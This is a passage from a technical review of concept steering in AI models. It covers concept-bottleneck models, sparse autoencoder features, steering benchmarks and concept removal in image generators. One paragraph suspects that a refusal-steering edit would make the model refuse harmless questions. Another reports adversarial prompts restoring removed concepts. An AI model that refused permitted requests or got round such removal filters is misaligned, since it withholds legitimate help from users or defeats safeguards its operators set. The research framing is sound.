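Here s sets the strength, and a token's alignment is the amount by which a unit of the concept's direction raises its score. Without the maximum, the rule would promote any token with a negative alignment. Madsen and colleagues saw this with a concept for academic and commercial publishing, where plain subtraction made publishing terms less likely but also boosted unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints". With invented alignments of 0.8 for "publisher" and −0.5 for "breakpoints" and a strength of 4, plain subtraction would lower the first score by 3.2 and raise the second by 2.0. With the maximum, the rule still lowers the first score by 3.2 but leaves the second unchanged.

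The residual cannot undo this edit either, because the change comes after the sum. But the formula does not contain the concept's value, so the penalty is the same whether or not the text relates to publishing. If "press" is among the affected words, it is penalized as much in a recipe that needs a garlic press as in an article about a university press. In effect, the rule applies a weighted list of discouraged words derived from the concept's direction.

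### Which effects a user can predict

The exact split makes it possible to predict the effect of changing a concept value while the residual stays fixed, as the weights do in a linear classifier. The effect of the gated rule is equally predictable. Adding or subtracting a direction in earlier layers has a less predictable effect, because the altered states pass through the rest of the network and change all the concept values.

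Setting a concept's value while holding the residual fixed simply edits one term of the sum that makes up each score, which is how Madsen and colleagues describe steering in their model. But their steering tests used the addition at many layers, whose effect can't be predicted this way from the exact split.

Even an exact prediction covers only one step of generation. Once an edit changes one token, the model fills in the remaining tokens around different text. The edit can also change the order in which the model fills them in, because it starts with the position where it is most confident.

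### Steering before and after special training

Madsen and colleagues tested steering on 72 randomly chosen concepts, using a protocol adapted from *AxBench*. The model continued a fixed prompt for 128 tokens, and Mistral-Small scored each text from 0 to 2 for the concept and for quality. For comparison, they put the concept's name and description in front of the prompt without altering the model's internal states. The "short run" in the table is a trial of mid-training on 10 billion tokens.

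| Model | Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | None | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| After pretraining | Prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| After pretraining | Steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Short run, no steering training | Steering | 1.208 | 0.989 | 1.088 |
| Short run, with steering training | Steering | 1.244 | 1.139 | 1.189 |
| Final base model | Steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

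After pretraining, steering brought out the concept slightly more strongly than prompting but produced much worse text, so prompting had the better harmonic score. For about a third of the concepts, mostly rarer ones, the concept's own value stayed near zero at every steering strength, even while the model was receiving the concept's direction.

This was a poor result for a model built around its concepts. Madsen and colleagues attribute it to the absence of added directions during pretraining, which made every such edit off-distribution. Classifiers had the same problem until researchers included corrections in their training. The concept loss may also have contributed, because a rare concept is absent from almost every chunk, so training nearly always pushes its value down.

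The remedy was to include steering in mid-training. This required a new dataset of about 400 million tokens, with concept labels for individual tokens instead of whole chunks. The procedure adds a concept's direction at hidden positions where the concept belongs, and adds two new losses to the token loss.

The respond loss is the negative logarithm of the concept's value at those positions. It falls from 3.0 when the value is 0.05 to 0.1 when the value is 0.9, so it trains the unit to become active when the model receives the unit's direction.

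The express loss trains the model to use words typical of a concept. For each concept, Madsen and colleagues list the tokens that are much more common in text with that concept than in the corpus as a whole. For "tenant-landlord law", the list might contain "landlord", "lease" and "deposit". The loss is the negative logarithm of the total probability that the model gives to the listed tokens, so it is 2.3 when that probability is 10% and 0.7 when it is 50%. By itself, this loss would reward the model for repeating "landlord", which is one reason to keep training with the token loss as well.

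The two short runs in the table show the effect of this training. Most of the improvement was in quality, which rose by 0.150, while the concept score rose by 0.036. Results on five ability benchmarks hardly changed. Steering also improved in the run without steering training, from 1.020 to 1.088, so further ordinary training helped too.

The final model scored 1.148, lower than the short run's 1.189. Both models had four passes over the steering data near the start of mid-training, about 1.6 billion tokens in total. The final model then had nearly 150 billion tokens of ordinary training, compared with fewer than 10 billion in the short run. Some of the steering data's effect may have faded over that time, although the two runs also used different mixtures of text.

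Madsen and colleagues report no prompting score for any model after pretraining. The only available comparison is between the final model's score of 1.148 with steering and the older model's 1.156 with prompting. Mid-training raised the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about 17 percentage points, and its data included examples of following instructions, so prompting would probably have improved too. There is thus no evidence that steering Steerling-8B works better than describing the concept in the prompt.

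A later version of the model, trained to follow instructions, has no published steering scores. Its training left out the respond and express losses. The independence loss had fallen to 1.55 in mid-training but rose to 2.86, so the named and unnamed parts overlapped more than before.

### Two other tests from Guide Labs

In February 2026, Nguyen published a separate test with 100 concepts and 20 prompts for each. Steering raised the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered quality from 1.633 to 1.371, for a harmonic score of 0.997. These figures are not comparable with those in the table because the prompts and concepts were different. Even the unsteered text scored about half a point higher for quality than in the other test. This test had no prompting baseline either. Nguyen also demonstrates edits that combine several concepts, but reports scores only for single-concept edits.

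A month later, Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) tried to stop the base model from answering harmful requests, such as questions about making explosives. One method suppressed the concepts behind a harmful answer. Another recorded the concept values for the sentence "I cannot help with that" and imposed them on the model when it answered the harmful prompt. The share of prompts that got a harmful answer fell from 80% to 29%. According to Guide Labs, this effect was larger than that of training a LLaMA model of similar size on 10,000 corrective examples.

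This is some evidence that concept edits can usefully change the model's behaviour. But imposing the concept values from a refusal should make the model refuse any question, and the test did not include harmless ones. A practical system would also need to recognise which prompts require the edit. Guide Labs acknowledges that it has only begun to test the method's reliability.

### Do the names describe the computation?

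A sceptic could object to this whole approach on the grounds that rewarding a model for concept values that match the labels teaches it to produce those values, but not necessarily to use them when generating text. If the model doesn't use them, the values only appear to explain its output.

Madsen and colleagues respond by distinguishing causal from semantic faithfulness. An explanation is causally faithful if the concept values are part of the computation, if they correctly predict the effect of an edit, and if training prepared the model for edits of that kind. It is semantically faithful if the concept names are accurate and the concepts account for enough of the output. A model with leakage can be causally faithful without being semantically faithful. In their example, a unit called "sports" also carries information about gender, yet the arithmetic may still perfectly predict the effect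 of changing it.

The exact split therefore proves little about whether the concept names are accurate. The case for causal faithfulness is also weaker than it appears, because the concept values are part of the sum but have no effect on an unedited output when the full residual is included. The residual is usually small, but this does not establish causal faithfulness, since the reconstruction loss trains the unnamed part to supply whatever the named part lacks.

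The evidence for the names also relies heavily on one language model, Mistral-Small, which wrote the original tags, named the concepts, rated the labels, judged whether the directions matched their names and scored the steered texts. If it makes the same mistake about a concept each time, these checks could all give the same wrong result. The human study independently checks the names, but only against lists of words from the labelled text.

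Steering provides better evidence because it tests how changing the model affects what it writes. The concept score rose from 0.033 without steering to 1.247 with it in the final model, which shows that the learned directions generally promote text about the concepts they are named after. It does not show that the units' values correctly measure those concepts in ordinary use. After pretraining, a third of the units stayed inactive even when the model was steered with their own directions, so a unit's value may not reflect the presence of its direction. The respond loss reduces this problem by training each unit to detect its own direction, which is different from detecting the concept in a text.

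Testing what each value means would require changing one value at a time, holding the residual fixed, and having people judge the result. The refusal experiment comes closest to this, but it copies a whole pattern of values at once, so it cannot show what any single value means.

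## Steering dense models with sparse autoencoder features

The designer of a concept layer has to choose its concepts before training, whereas researchers name the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) only after training it. But SAE training doesn't tie a feature to a name or prepare the model for edits to that feature.

### Learning the features and naming them

To train an SAE, researchers run a large amount of text through the model and record its state at one layer, a vector x, for every token. An encoder turns x into a much longer vector z of feature values, and a decoder rebuilds the state from those values:

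z = σ(x W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = z W_dec + b_dec

Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × number of features with a nonzero value

In Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, the function σ sets any value below a learned threshold to zero. The penalty makes the SAE describe each state with only a few features. For example, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 features on states of 2,304 numbers, and 80 to 320 features were active at a time. Training each SAE took about 12 hours on a single graphics processor.

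Each feature f has a row in W_dec, a direction d_f in the space of internal states. To name a feature, researchers usually collect the texts that activate it most and ask a language model for a short description. They then test whether a language model can use the description to predict which new texts activate the feature. Korznikov and colleagues used up to 15 texts to write each description and 100 to test it, half of which activated the feature. The website Neuronpedia publishes labels of this kind for Gemma Scope. These labels describe what activates a feature, which may differ from how the feature affects the output.

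### Adding and clamping a direction

The simplest edit works like amplification in Steerling-8B, adding the feature's direction with some strength α:

new state = x + α × d_f

The alternative is to clamp the feature. The software encodes the state, sets the feature's value to α, decodes, and adds back whatever the SAE had failed to reproduce:

new state = x̂(z with the value of f set to α) + (x − x̂)

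Because the decoder is linear, clamping feature f to α changes the activation x to x + (α − old value) × d_f, where d_f is the feature's decoder vector. It therefore adds less where the feature is already active.

In an invented example, a model's states have two numbers and the SAE has two features, "travel" with direction (1, 0) and "baseball" with direction (0.6, 0.8). For the state (2.5, 0.5), the encoder returns 2 for "travel" and 0.5 for "baseball". The decoder reconstructs (2.3, 0.4), leaving an error of (0.2, 0.1). Clamping "baseball" to 5 changes the decoder's output to (5.0, 4.0), and adding back the error gives a new state of (5.2, 4.1). Adding 4.5 × (0.6, 0.8) to the original state gives the same result.

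The edit also moved the state by 2.7 along the "travel" direction, an unintended change. With 73,728 directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions, some overlap is unavoidable.

### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues steered the instruction-tuned two- and nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models at two layers each. For each layer, they drew 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels, so each concept had an SAE feature that was supposed to represent it. The models answered ten ordinary instructions per concept at each of 14 steering strengths. A judge gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, and the overall score is their harmonic mean.

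The supervised methods learned from up to 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without. The simplest of them, difference of means, does no training at all:

direction = average state in texts with the concept − average state in texts without it

ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single direction to both detect and produce a concept. LoReFT and LoRA are fine-tuning methods that train only a small number of parameters. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the experimenters placed that instruction before the user's request.

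| Method | Average | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.698 | 0.731 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.701 | 0.722 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.637 | 0.641 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.633 | 0.509 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.297 | 0.178 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.177 | 0.151 |
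| SAE feature chosen from labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.166 | 0.132 |

Full fine-tuning, which Wu and colleagues had the resources to run for only 20 concepts on the smaller model, averaged 0.676. Prompting scored more than five times as high as SAE features and won 94.5% of the comparisons on individual concepts. Difference of means beat SAE features much less consistently, winning 58.7% of the comparisons.

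For the last row, Wu and colleagues ignored the features' labels and picked the feature that best recognised the concept in the labelled examples. This feature ranked a random text with the concept above one without it 91.7% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the feature with the matching label, but steering got slightly worse. A feature can evidently detect a concept well and still be useless for producing it.

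Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the machine-written labels often describe individual words and miss more abstract ideas, and that this partly explains the low SAE scores. The benchmark tested whether each feature could produce what its label named, so a feature with a wrong label failed even if it could steer the model well toward something else.

### Choosing features by what they do

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, separate features that respond to a concept in the input from features that promote it in the output. They first multiply a feature's direction by the model's output weights, which gives a list of the 20 tokens it promotes most directly. The input score is the share of the tokens activating the feature most strongly that are also on this list. For the output score, they steer the feature hard on the neutral opening "In my experience," and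 measure how far the best-placed token on the list rises:

output score = increase in (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

This takes a single run of the model per feature and no example texts.

Few features score highly on both measures. Features with high input scores are concentrated in the early layers, and those with high output scores in the later ones. For example, a feature at layer 8 of the smaller Gemma model activates on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. Weak steering with this feature has no effect, and strong steering produces "school school school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature at layer 22 has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable steering strength, it makes the model continue "She saw" by describing a girl in the crowd whose hair is a mess.

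Arad and colleagues then repeated the *AxBench* test on the nine-billion-parameter model and dropped features with low output scores:

| SAE features used | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, in the rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

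Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold gain, which is correct relative to the published *AxBench* score. However, the strictest filter improved on their own unfiltered rerun by 86% at layer 20 and only 21% at layer 31. Most of the apparent improvement at layer 31 was present before any filtering. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain why the unfiltered rerun scored higher than the published result.

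With the filter, SAE features beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31 and reached 87% of its score at layer 20. But filtering out a feature also removes its concept from the SAE scores, while the published ReFT-r1 scores cover all 500 concepts. In a broader sample from every layer, even the threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of features. The filtered scores therefore indicate how well the remaining features steer, but they are a poor guide to how likely a user is to find a feature for a particular concept.

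### New labels for old features

*Steering LLMs?* (May 2026) keeps the features but replaces their labels with topic tags that users gave to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law. A feature counts as detecting a tag in a post if it is active on a large enough share of the post's tokens. The paper computes an F1 score for every pair of feature and tag, adjusted so that common and rare tags are comparable. It discards tags that don't meet a 50-post threshold and features with an output score below 0.001, then keeps the 50 best matches.

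The study steered the nine-billion-parameter Gemma model by clamping features at layers 17 and 32. For several forums, the overall score was close to LoRA's score of about 0.6 in *AxBench*, and roughly three to four times what Wu and colleagues had reported for SAEs. Prompting still scored higher, and it also improved with the new labels, probably because "baseball" is easier to act on than a long machine-written description. SAE steering nearly matched prompting on the concept rating alone, and its lower overall score was mostly due to the rest of the answer.

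In one printed example of the problem, the model with a clamped "alcohol" feature was asked how to say "good evening" in French. It answered "Bonsoir" and then warned against excessive drinking. In another, with a feature for ornithology, it described Walt Disney as "a rather plain, mousey-looking bird" who grew up among finches. The judge gave that text no points for its concept, which seems harsh and suggests that the judge misses some successful edits.

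The source of the improvement is only partly clear. Leaving out the output score made little difference, so choosing features by their effect can't be the main reason here. The selected features steered better than random ones even under their original Neuronpedia labels, so some of the gain came from selecting better features rather than renaming them. *Steering LLMs?* also chose the strength separately for each feature. It says that *AxBench* used a single strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues write that they too chose the strength separately for each concept. The newer study did base its choice on more instructions.

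Both replies make a convincing case that *AxBench* underestimated the best SAE features. Neither tests whether a user who starts with a concept can find a feature for it, since both start from the features and keep those that look promising. The method also could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the available SAEs.

### Reasoning and formatting

Some useful edits change how a model answers, and an experimenter can often check these without a judge. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, compared single SAE features with the average difference between the model's states for prompts with and without an instruction. To choose a feature, Xie listed those most active at the last token of each kind of prompt and removed any that appeared in both lists. For example, when the instruction was to answer in JSON, a structured data format, this removed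 features for general programming topics.

The percentages below show how often the nine-billion-parameter Gemma model followed two formatting instructions from IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check:

| Method | JSON | Lowercase |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference | 97.6 | 95.6 |
| Best SAE feature | 43.9 | 92.2 |
| Another selected SAE feature | 25.6 | 91.1 |

The Neuronpedia labels would have misled a user in both the JSON and lowercase tasks. For JSON, a third candidate feature scored zero, although its label also mentioned JSON. Adding the word "JSON" to the prompt scored 67.1%. The two lowercase features had labels with no evident connection to lowercase writing, yet both outperformed the written instruction, which scored 80.0%.

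For mathematics, Xie used features that set off step-by-step reasoning in models without instruction training. Steering at a constant strength often made the model repeat a word, so the strength decreased with each generated token t:

strength = α / (1 + ωt)^k

The steering strength started at 400 or 600 and fell to about 1 within eight or nine tokens, so the feature could start a line of reasoning and leave the model to finish it. The effect was similar to adding a guiding word to the prompt. Xie reports that SAE steering outperformed average differences on mathematical benchmarks and matched them on IFEval overall, though clearly not on JSON. Mathematics is a favourable case because steering at the start is enough, whereas a concept usually has to remain present throughout a text.

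### Predicting side effects

Raising the steering strength in *AxBench* steadily lowered the instruction-following score for every method. Some features do more damage than others. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tried to predict which ones from properties that can be measured without steering. These include how close other features' directions are to the feature's own, how often the feature is active together with others, and how strongly its direction affects the token scores.

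Duan measured two kinds of side effect for 300 features in each of four models. The first is instability, where the same edit shifts the token scores in different directions in different contexts. It is measured by the average cosine similarity between the shift in each context and the mean shift, with higher values indicating more stability. The second is collateral change, the number of features at a later layer whose values move by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the effect on the token scores.

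A simple regression on the advance measurements ranked features fairly well. Across the four models, the rank correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.40 to 0.59 for stability and 0.38 to 0.63 for the number of disturbed features, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The best single predictor varied. In GPT-2 it was crowding among the directions, as the overlap between "travel" and "baseball" would suggest. In Llama-3.1-8B, the direct effect on token scores best predicted collateral change.

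Duan then used the predictions to pick "clean" and "messy" features that the regression had not seen, and steered them on new texts:

| Model | Stability, clean | Stability, messy | Collateral, clean | Collateral, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.486 | 4.010 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.682 | 0.707 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.433 | 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.209 | 0.281 |

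GPT-2 was the only model in which the selection both increased stability and reduced collateral change. In Pythia it reliably improved only stability, and in Llama it reliably reduced only collateral change, by about a quarter. In Gemma, collateral change fell slightly and stability also fell, though the drop in stability could be chance. The low stability in the two larger models is a concern in itself, because it means the same edit has quite different effects on the next word in different contexts.

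Duan's edits were also very weak. Duan added a feature's direction with a strength of 1 at a single token, while *Steering LLMs?* clamped features to values between 100 and 575 at every token. When Duan doubled the strength in GPT-2, the advantage in collateral change faded. Predictions that hold for weak edits may not hold for edits strong enough to change the subject of a text. Duan also did not score any steered texts.

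### Do random features do as well?

The strongest doubt about SAEs is whether they find a model's real features. Korznikov and colleagues first tested this on artificial states, each a sum of about 20 out of 3,200 known directions, and found that an SAE can reconstruct states well without recovering most of the directions that make them up. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four types of SAE tested reproduced about 71% of the variation in the states but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions. The fourth type recovered 43%.

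In a real language model nobody knows the true directions, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with deliberately handicapped ones. In one version, the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, the encoder's did, which fixed at random what each feature responds to. A milder version let the decoder's directions change but kept each one at a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start. The scores are for one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B:

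| SAE | Interpretability of features | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.90 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.88 | up to 0.78 |
| Random decoder | – | 0.57–0.62 |
| Random encoder | – | 0.63 |

Interpretability here is the accuracy of predictions made from the machine-written descriptions. The editing test takes a statement such as "Paris is in France" and replaces some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model's output should now place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language of its inhabitants.

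The near-equal scores come from the least restricted version, which is only partly random. Its cosine limit of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves considerable room for learning. SAEs with fully random parts were clearly worse at editing facts, and only about 30% of the features with a random encoder had interpretability scores above 0.7. A score of about 0.6 from random directions is still concerning. The editing test trains a selector to decide which feature values to swap, and with tens of thousands of features available, the selector may account for much of the success.

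Other studies support the suspicion that the tests are too easy. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights and got features about as interpretable as those of trained models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited the metrics of SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs, and recommended abandoning two of them. The others vary more between runs and separate good SAEs from poor ones less well than researchers had assumed.

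Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs. They did not try open-ended steering, where choosing better features improves results, which suggests that features do differ in useful ways. A convincing label is very weak evidence that a feature will work for steering, so an experimenter has to edit the feature and look at the output.

### Removing a concept from an image generator

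A more practical use is to stop a trained image generator from drawing something, such as a living artist's style. In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) do this with a transcoder, a relative of the SAE. An SAE reconstructs its own input, whereas a transcoder learns to reproduce what a layer does to its input, so it can replace that layer. Their method, BLOCK, replaces the narrow layer that passes the encoded prompt to the image-making part of the network.

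The transcoder represents each word of the prompt with 32 active features. To remove "Van Gogh", the method finds the features that are active for those words and rewrites their decoder directions. Together they now produce the output that an empty prompt would have produced:

new direction = (value of the paired empty-prompt feature / old value of this feature) × direction of the paired feature

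Unlike the other edits in this section, this one permanently changes the model's weights. Kumar and colleagues designed it this way so that people who download an open model cannot simply remove the filter, as they could with an external SAE.

They tested BLOCK on four generators and used a vision-language model to recognise ten styles and 20 kinds of object. Removal counts as successful when the judge does not recognise the requested concept in the image. By that standard, a generator that draws a style badly succeeds without any edit, so the table includes the failure rate of the unedited generators, in percent:

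| Generator | Style missing, unedited | Style missing, BLOCK | Object missing, unedited | Object missing, BLOCK | Other objects still recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 37.9 | 69.6 | 5.7 | 68.0 | 93.0 |
| Flux | 68.2 | 88.6 | 4.7 | 93.2 | 96.6 |
| Infinity-2B | 61.2 | 86.8 | 4.4 | 91.2 | 84.5 |
| Infinity-8B | 36.8 | 85.4 | 3.6 | 90.2 | 95.7 |

The object results are strong on three of the four generators, and removing one object mostly left the other objects recognisable. The style results call for more caution because two competing methods scored 66.5% and 67.4% on Flux, no better than leaving the generator unedited.

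On Stable Diffusion 3.5, Kumar and colleagues also compared BLOCK with SAeUron, a 2025 method that suppresses SAE features in the middle of the network. SAeUron removed styles 66.5% of the time and objects 64.5%, both about three percentage points below BLOCK. Whether the transcoder had seen a style in training made a larger difference. When it had seen only five of the ten styles, removal succeeded 71.2% of the time for those five and 52.6% for the rest.

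Concept removal also has to withstand users who try to get around it. Attackers using prompts optimised to bring back a removed concept succeeded 58.1% of the time on the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 25.2% of the time after BLOCK.

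## Comparing concept layers with sparse autoencoder features

Most studies test either concept layers or SAE features, and they use different models. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) come closest to a direct test in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*. They removed the weakest features from a trained SAE and added a small supervised concept layer, adapted from the concept-bottleneck autoencoder for image generators, to create what they call a CB-SAE.

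In each of the three systems, the SAE works on the internal states of an image encoder. In the two versions of LLaVA, a language model uses the encoder's output to answer questions about an image. In UnCLIP, a generator uses the output to draw a new image.

### Scoring every feature

Kulkarni and colleagues first scored each of the SAE's 65,536 features in two ways. They measured interpretability with CLIP-Dissect, which records how strongly a feature responds to each photograph in a large set. It then compares these responses with CLIP's scores for how well each concept on a list fits the same photographs. The best-matching concept becomes the feature's label, and the closeness of the match is its interpretability score.

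To test steerability, they gave LLaVA a blank white image and asked it to say in exactly one word what the image showed. They set a feature's value to 50 and measured how close the answer was in meaning to the feature's label. A feature labelled "dishwasher" made LLaVA answer "dishwasher", but one labelled "file cabinet" made it answer "fax".

Only 18.8% of the features scored above average for both interpretability and steerability, and 36.3% scored below average for both. Using averages as the cutoffs made a result like this likely, because 38.7% of features were above average for interpretability and 43.9% for steerability, so two unrelated measures would put about 17% above average on both. The weak relationship between the two scores is more informative, and it fits what Arad and colleagues found in language models. When the steerability threshold was lowered to the average score of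 the encoder's own units without an SAE, the share of features that did well on both measures rose to 29.1%.

Many concepts that a user might want had no feature. The SAE covered 96.3% of a standard list of 1,197 visual concepts, but only 72.8% of a list of 4,729 concepts related to ImageNet, the photograph collection it had trained on, and 28.0% of 20,000 common English words. CLIP-Dissect gives each feature only one label, so a list with many near-synonyms will always show gaps. On the other hand, a concept counts as covered if it is the best match for any feature, even if the match is poor.

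### What the added concepts contributed

To build the CB-SAE, Kulkarni and colleagues added up each feature's two scores, kept the best 30,000 features and froze them. They then trained about 2,200 new units for the concepts on the ImageNet list that the remaining features lacked. The system receives

new state = part from the retained features + part from the five strongest new concepts + constant

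Training has three aims. The new state should match the original, the concept values should match labels supplied by CLIP, and the concept encoder should recover the same concepts from the new state. The third aim is meant to make edits work, but training never edits a concept, whereas the earlier autoencoder's training did. Including this aim improved steering by only 2.9%.

The table compares the CB-SAE with the original SAE. The first steering test sets all features except the one being steered to zero, while the second sets them to their values for a blank image. UnCLIP's steering scores are higher because they compare images with images instead of words with words.

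| System | Method | CLIP-Dissect | Monosemanticity | Steering, others zero | Steering, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | SAE | 0.154 | 0.517 | 0.198 | 0.203 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | CB-SAE | 0.244 | 0.556 | 0.261 | 0.250 |
| LLaVA-MORE | SAE | 0.194 | 0.553 | 0.179 | 0.177 |
| LLaVA-MORE | CB-SAE | 0.291 | 0.598 | 0.192 | 0.189 |
| UnCLIP | SAE | 0.058 | 0.540 | 0.642 | 0.654 |
| UnCLIP | CB-SAE | 0.092 | 0.594 | 0.659 | 0.664 |

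Kulkarni and colleagues report an average gain of 32.1% in interpretability, from gains of 33.0%, 29.0% and 34.3% for the three systems. They report an average gain of 14.5% in steerability, from gains of 27.5%, 14.0% and 2.1%. The 14.0% for LLaVA-MORE appears to be a mistake, because its two steering scores rose by 7.3% and 6.8%, which add up to about 14% but average 7.0%. Using 7.0% lowers the overall gain in steerability to 12.2%. The 14.5% also appears in the version published in 2026 at CVPR, a computer-vision conference.

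Most of the interpretability gain comes from the CLIP-Dissect score, which rose by 50–59%. That score favours the CB-SAE, because Kulkarni and colleagues used it to choose which features to keep and trained the new units to imitate CLIP. The monosemanticity score, which measures how consistently a feature responds to one kind of thing, rose by only 8–10%. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduced this score and found that it agreed with human judgements.

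A breakdown for LLaVA-1.5 shows where the improvement came from:

| Features scored | CLIP-Dissect | Steering, others zero | Steering, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| All SAE features | 0.154 | 0.198 | 0.203 |
| Discarded SAE features | 0.084 | 0.144 | 0.162 |
| Retained SAE features | 0.238 | 0.263 | 0.252 |
| New concept units | 0.323 | 0.231 | 0.219 |
| Whole CB-SAE | 0.244 | 0.261 | 0.250 |
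| Concept layer alone, no SAE | 0.308 | 0.238 | 0.232 |

The retained SAE features steer slightly better than the whole CB-SAE, so the average gain in steerability comes entirely from discarding weak features. That gain was nearly guaranteed, because Kulkarni and colleagues selected features partly by their steering scores and then reported the same kind of score. The new concept units steer better than the average SAE feature but worse than the retained ones. Their task was harder, though, because they represent only concepts that the retained features lack.

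The last row compares the two routes most directly, because it leaves out the SAE and gives every concept on the list its own unit. This layer steered 14% to 20% better than the full SAE, but 8% to 10% worse than the retained features. On average, then, the SAE would work better for a concept that has a good SAE feature, but editing a concept missing from the SAE would require the concept layer. The type of SAE also matters. A Top-k SAE scored 0.228 and 0.241 without pruning, about the same as the concept layer alone, even though four-fifths of its features never responded to any image.

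These results are weak evidence about bottlenecks trained with the model from the start. The encoders, language models and image generator had finished training before the concept layer was added, so none of them had learned to use its directions. One-word answers cannot show whether fluency was damaged, and a blank image contains nothing that competes with the requested concept. The score also compares the answer with CLIP-Dissect's label for a unit, which may differ from the concept the unit was trained to represent.

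### Adding labels to an SAE for text

*Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, by Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), provides a closer match for text. They compared several ways of steering the same frozen eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using the same labelled data. Their G-SAE reserves one feature for each labelled concept and trains its value toward 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. For the plain SAE, they used the labels after training to find the most informative feature. They also tested difference vectors computed from the model's states on labelled examples.

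The success rate in the table is the ordinary average of a concept classifier's score and a language model's rating of the writing:

| Method | Less toxicity | Shakespearean style | Both together | Fewer private details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Difference vector | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| Plain SAE | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| G-SAE | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.53 |

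Supervision helped most with style and privacy. In the privacy test, which covered 24 kinds of personal information, G-SAE adjusted the strength of each edit according to how active the concept already was. Some of its lead there may come from this adjustment rather than from better directions. Härle and colleagues did not test a plain written instruction. They found that a plain SAE needed 41 features on average to recognise a concept as accurately as one G-SAE feature, and that supervision also improved SAEs that had already been trained.

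In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) used a stricter test on GPT-2. They trained the model on facts about 1,000 invented people and gave its SAE a supervised feature for each of six kinds of fact. If the experimenter asks for a person's birth date but adds the direction for the "university" feature, the model should name that person's university. In the detailed results, this worked 84.7% of the time at the best layer and strength, although the paper's summary gives 94.8%. At five times that strength, success fell to 23%.

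In a second task, with 20 relations and two steps of reasoning, edits using the supervised features succeeded about four times as often as edits using a plain SAE. The supervised features also beat directions taken from a linear classifier trained to recognise the relations. However, successful editing depended on a loss that separates the named features from the side channel of unnamed ones. When Yang and colleagues removed this loss, the named features still identified the right kind of fact in 69% of reworded questions, but edits succeeded only 4.6% of the time.

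In both studies, using labels improved control even though the language model had no concept layer. A model trained with a concept layer would therefore have to outperform both supervised and plain SAEs to be worth using for steering.

### Sparsity without named concepts

A third design builds the sparsity of an SAE into the language model and uses no labels. In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) trained models whose states have 1,024 or 2,048 numbers. In every layer except the last two, the model keeps only the 64 largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. This restriction takes effect gradually over the first fifth of training. People then name the model's own units, much as they would name SAE features.

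This avoids a problem with SAEs, which can learn different features from the same model if they start from different random values. Takahashi and colleagues could also follow a single unit through training, and saw one become selective for the word "work" in nearly all layers.

The largest model's accuracy fell from 64.1% to 32.6% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and from 37.5% to 27.9% on HellaSwag. Guessing gives about 25% on both. Takahashi and colleagues describe the differences as "just a few points", which is true only of some of the other benchmarks.

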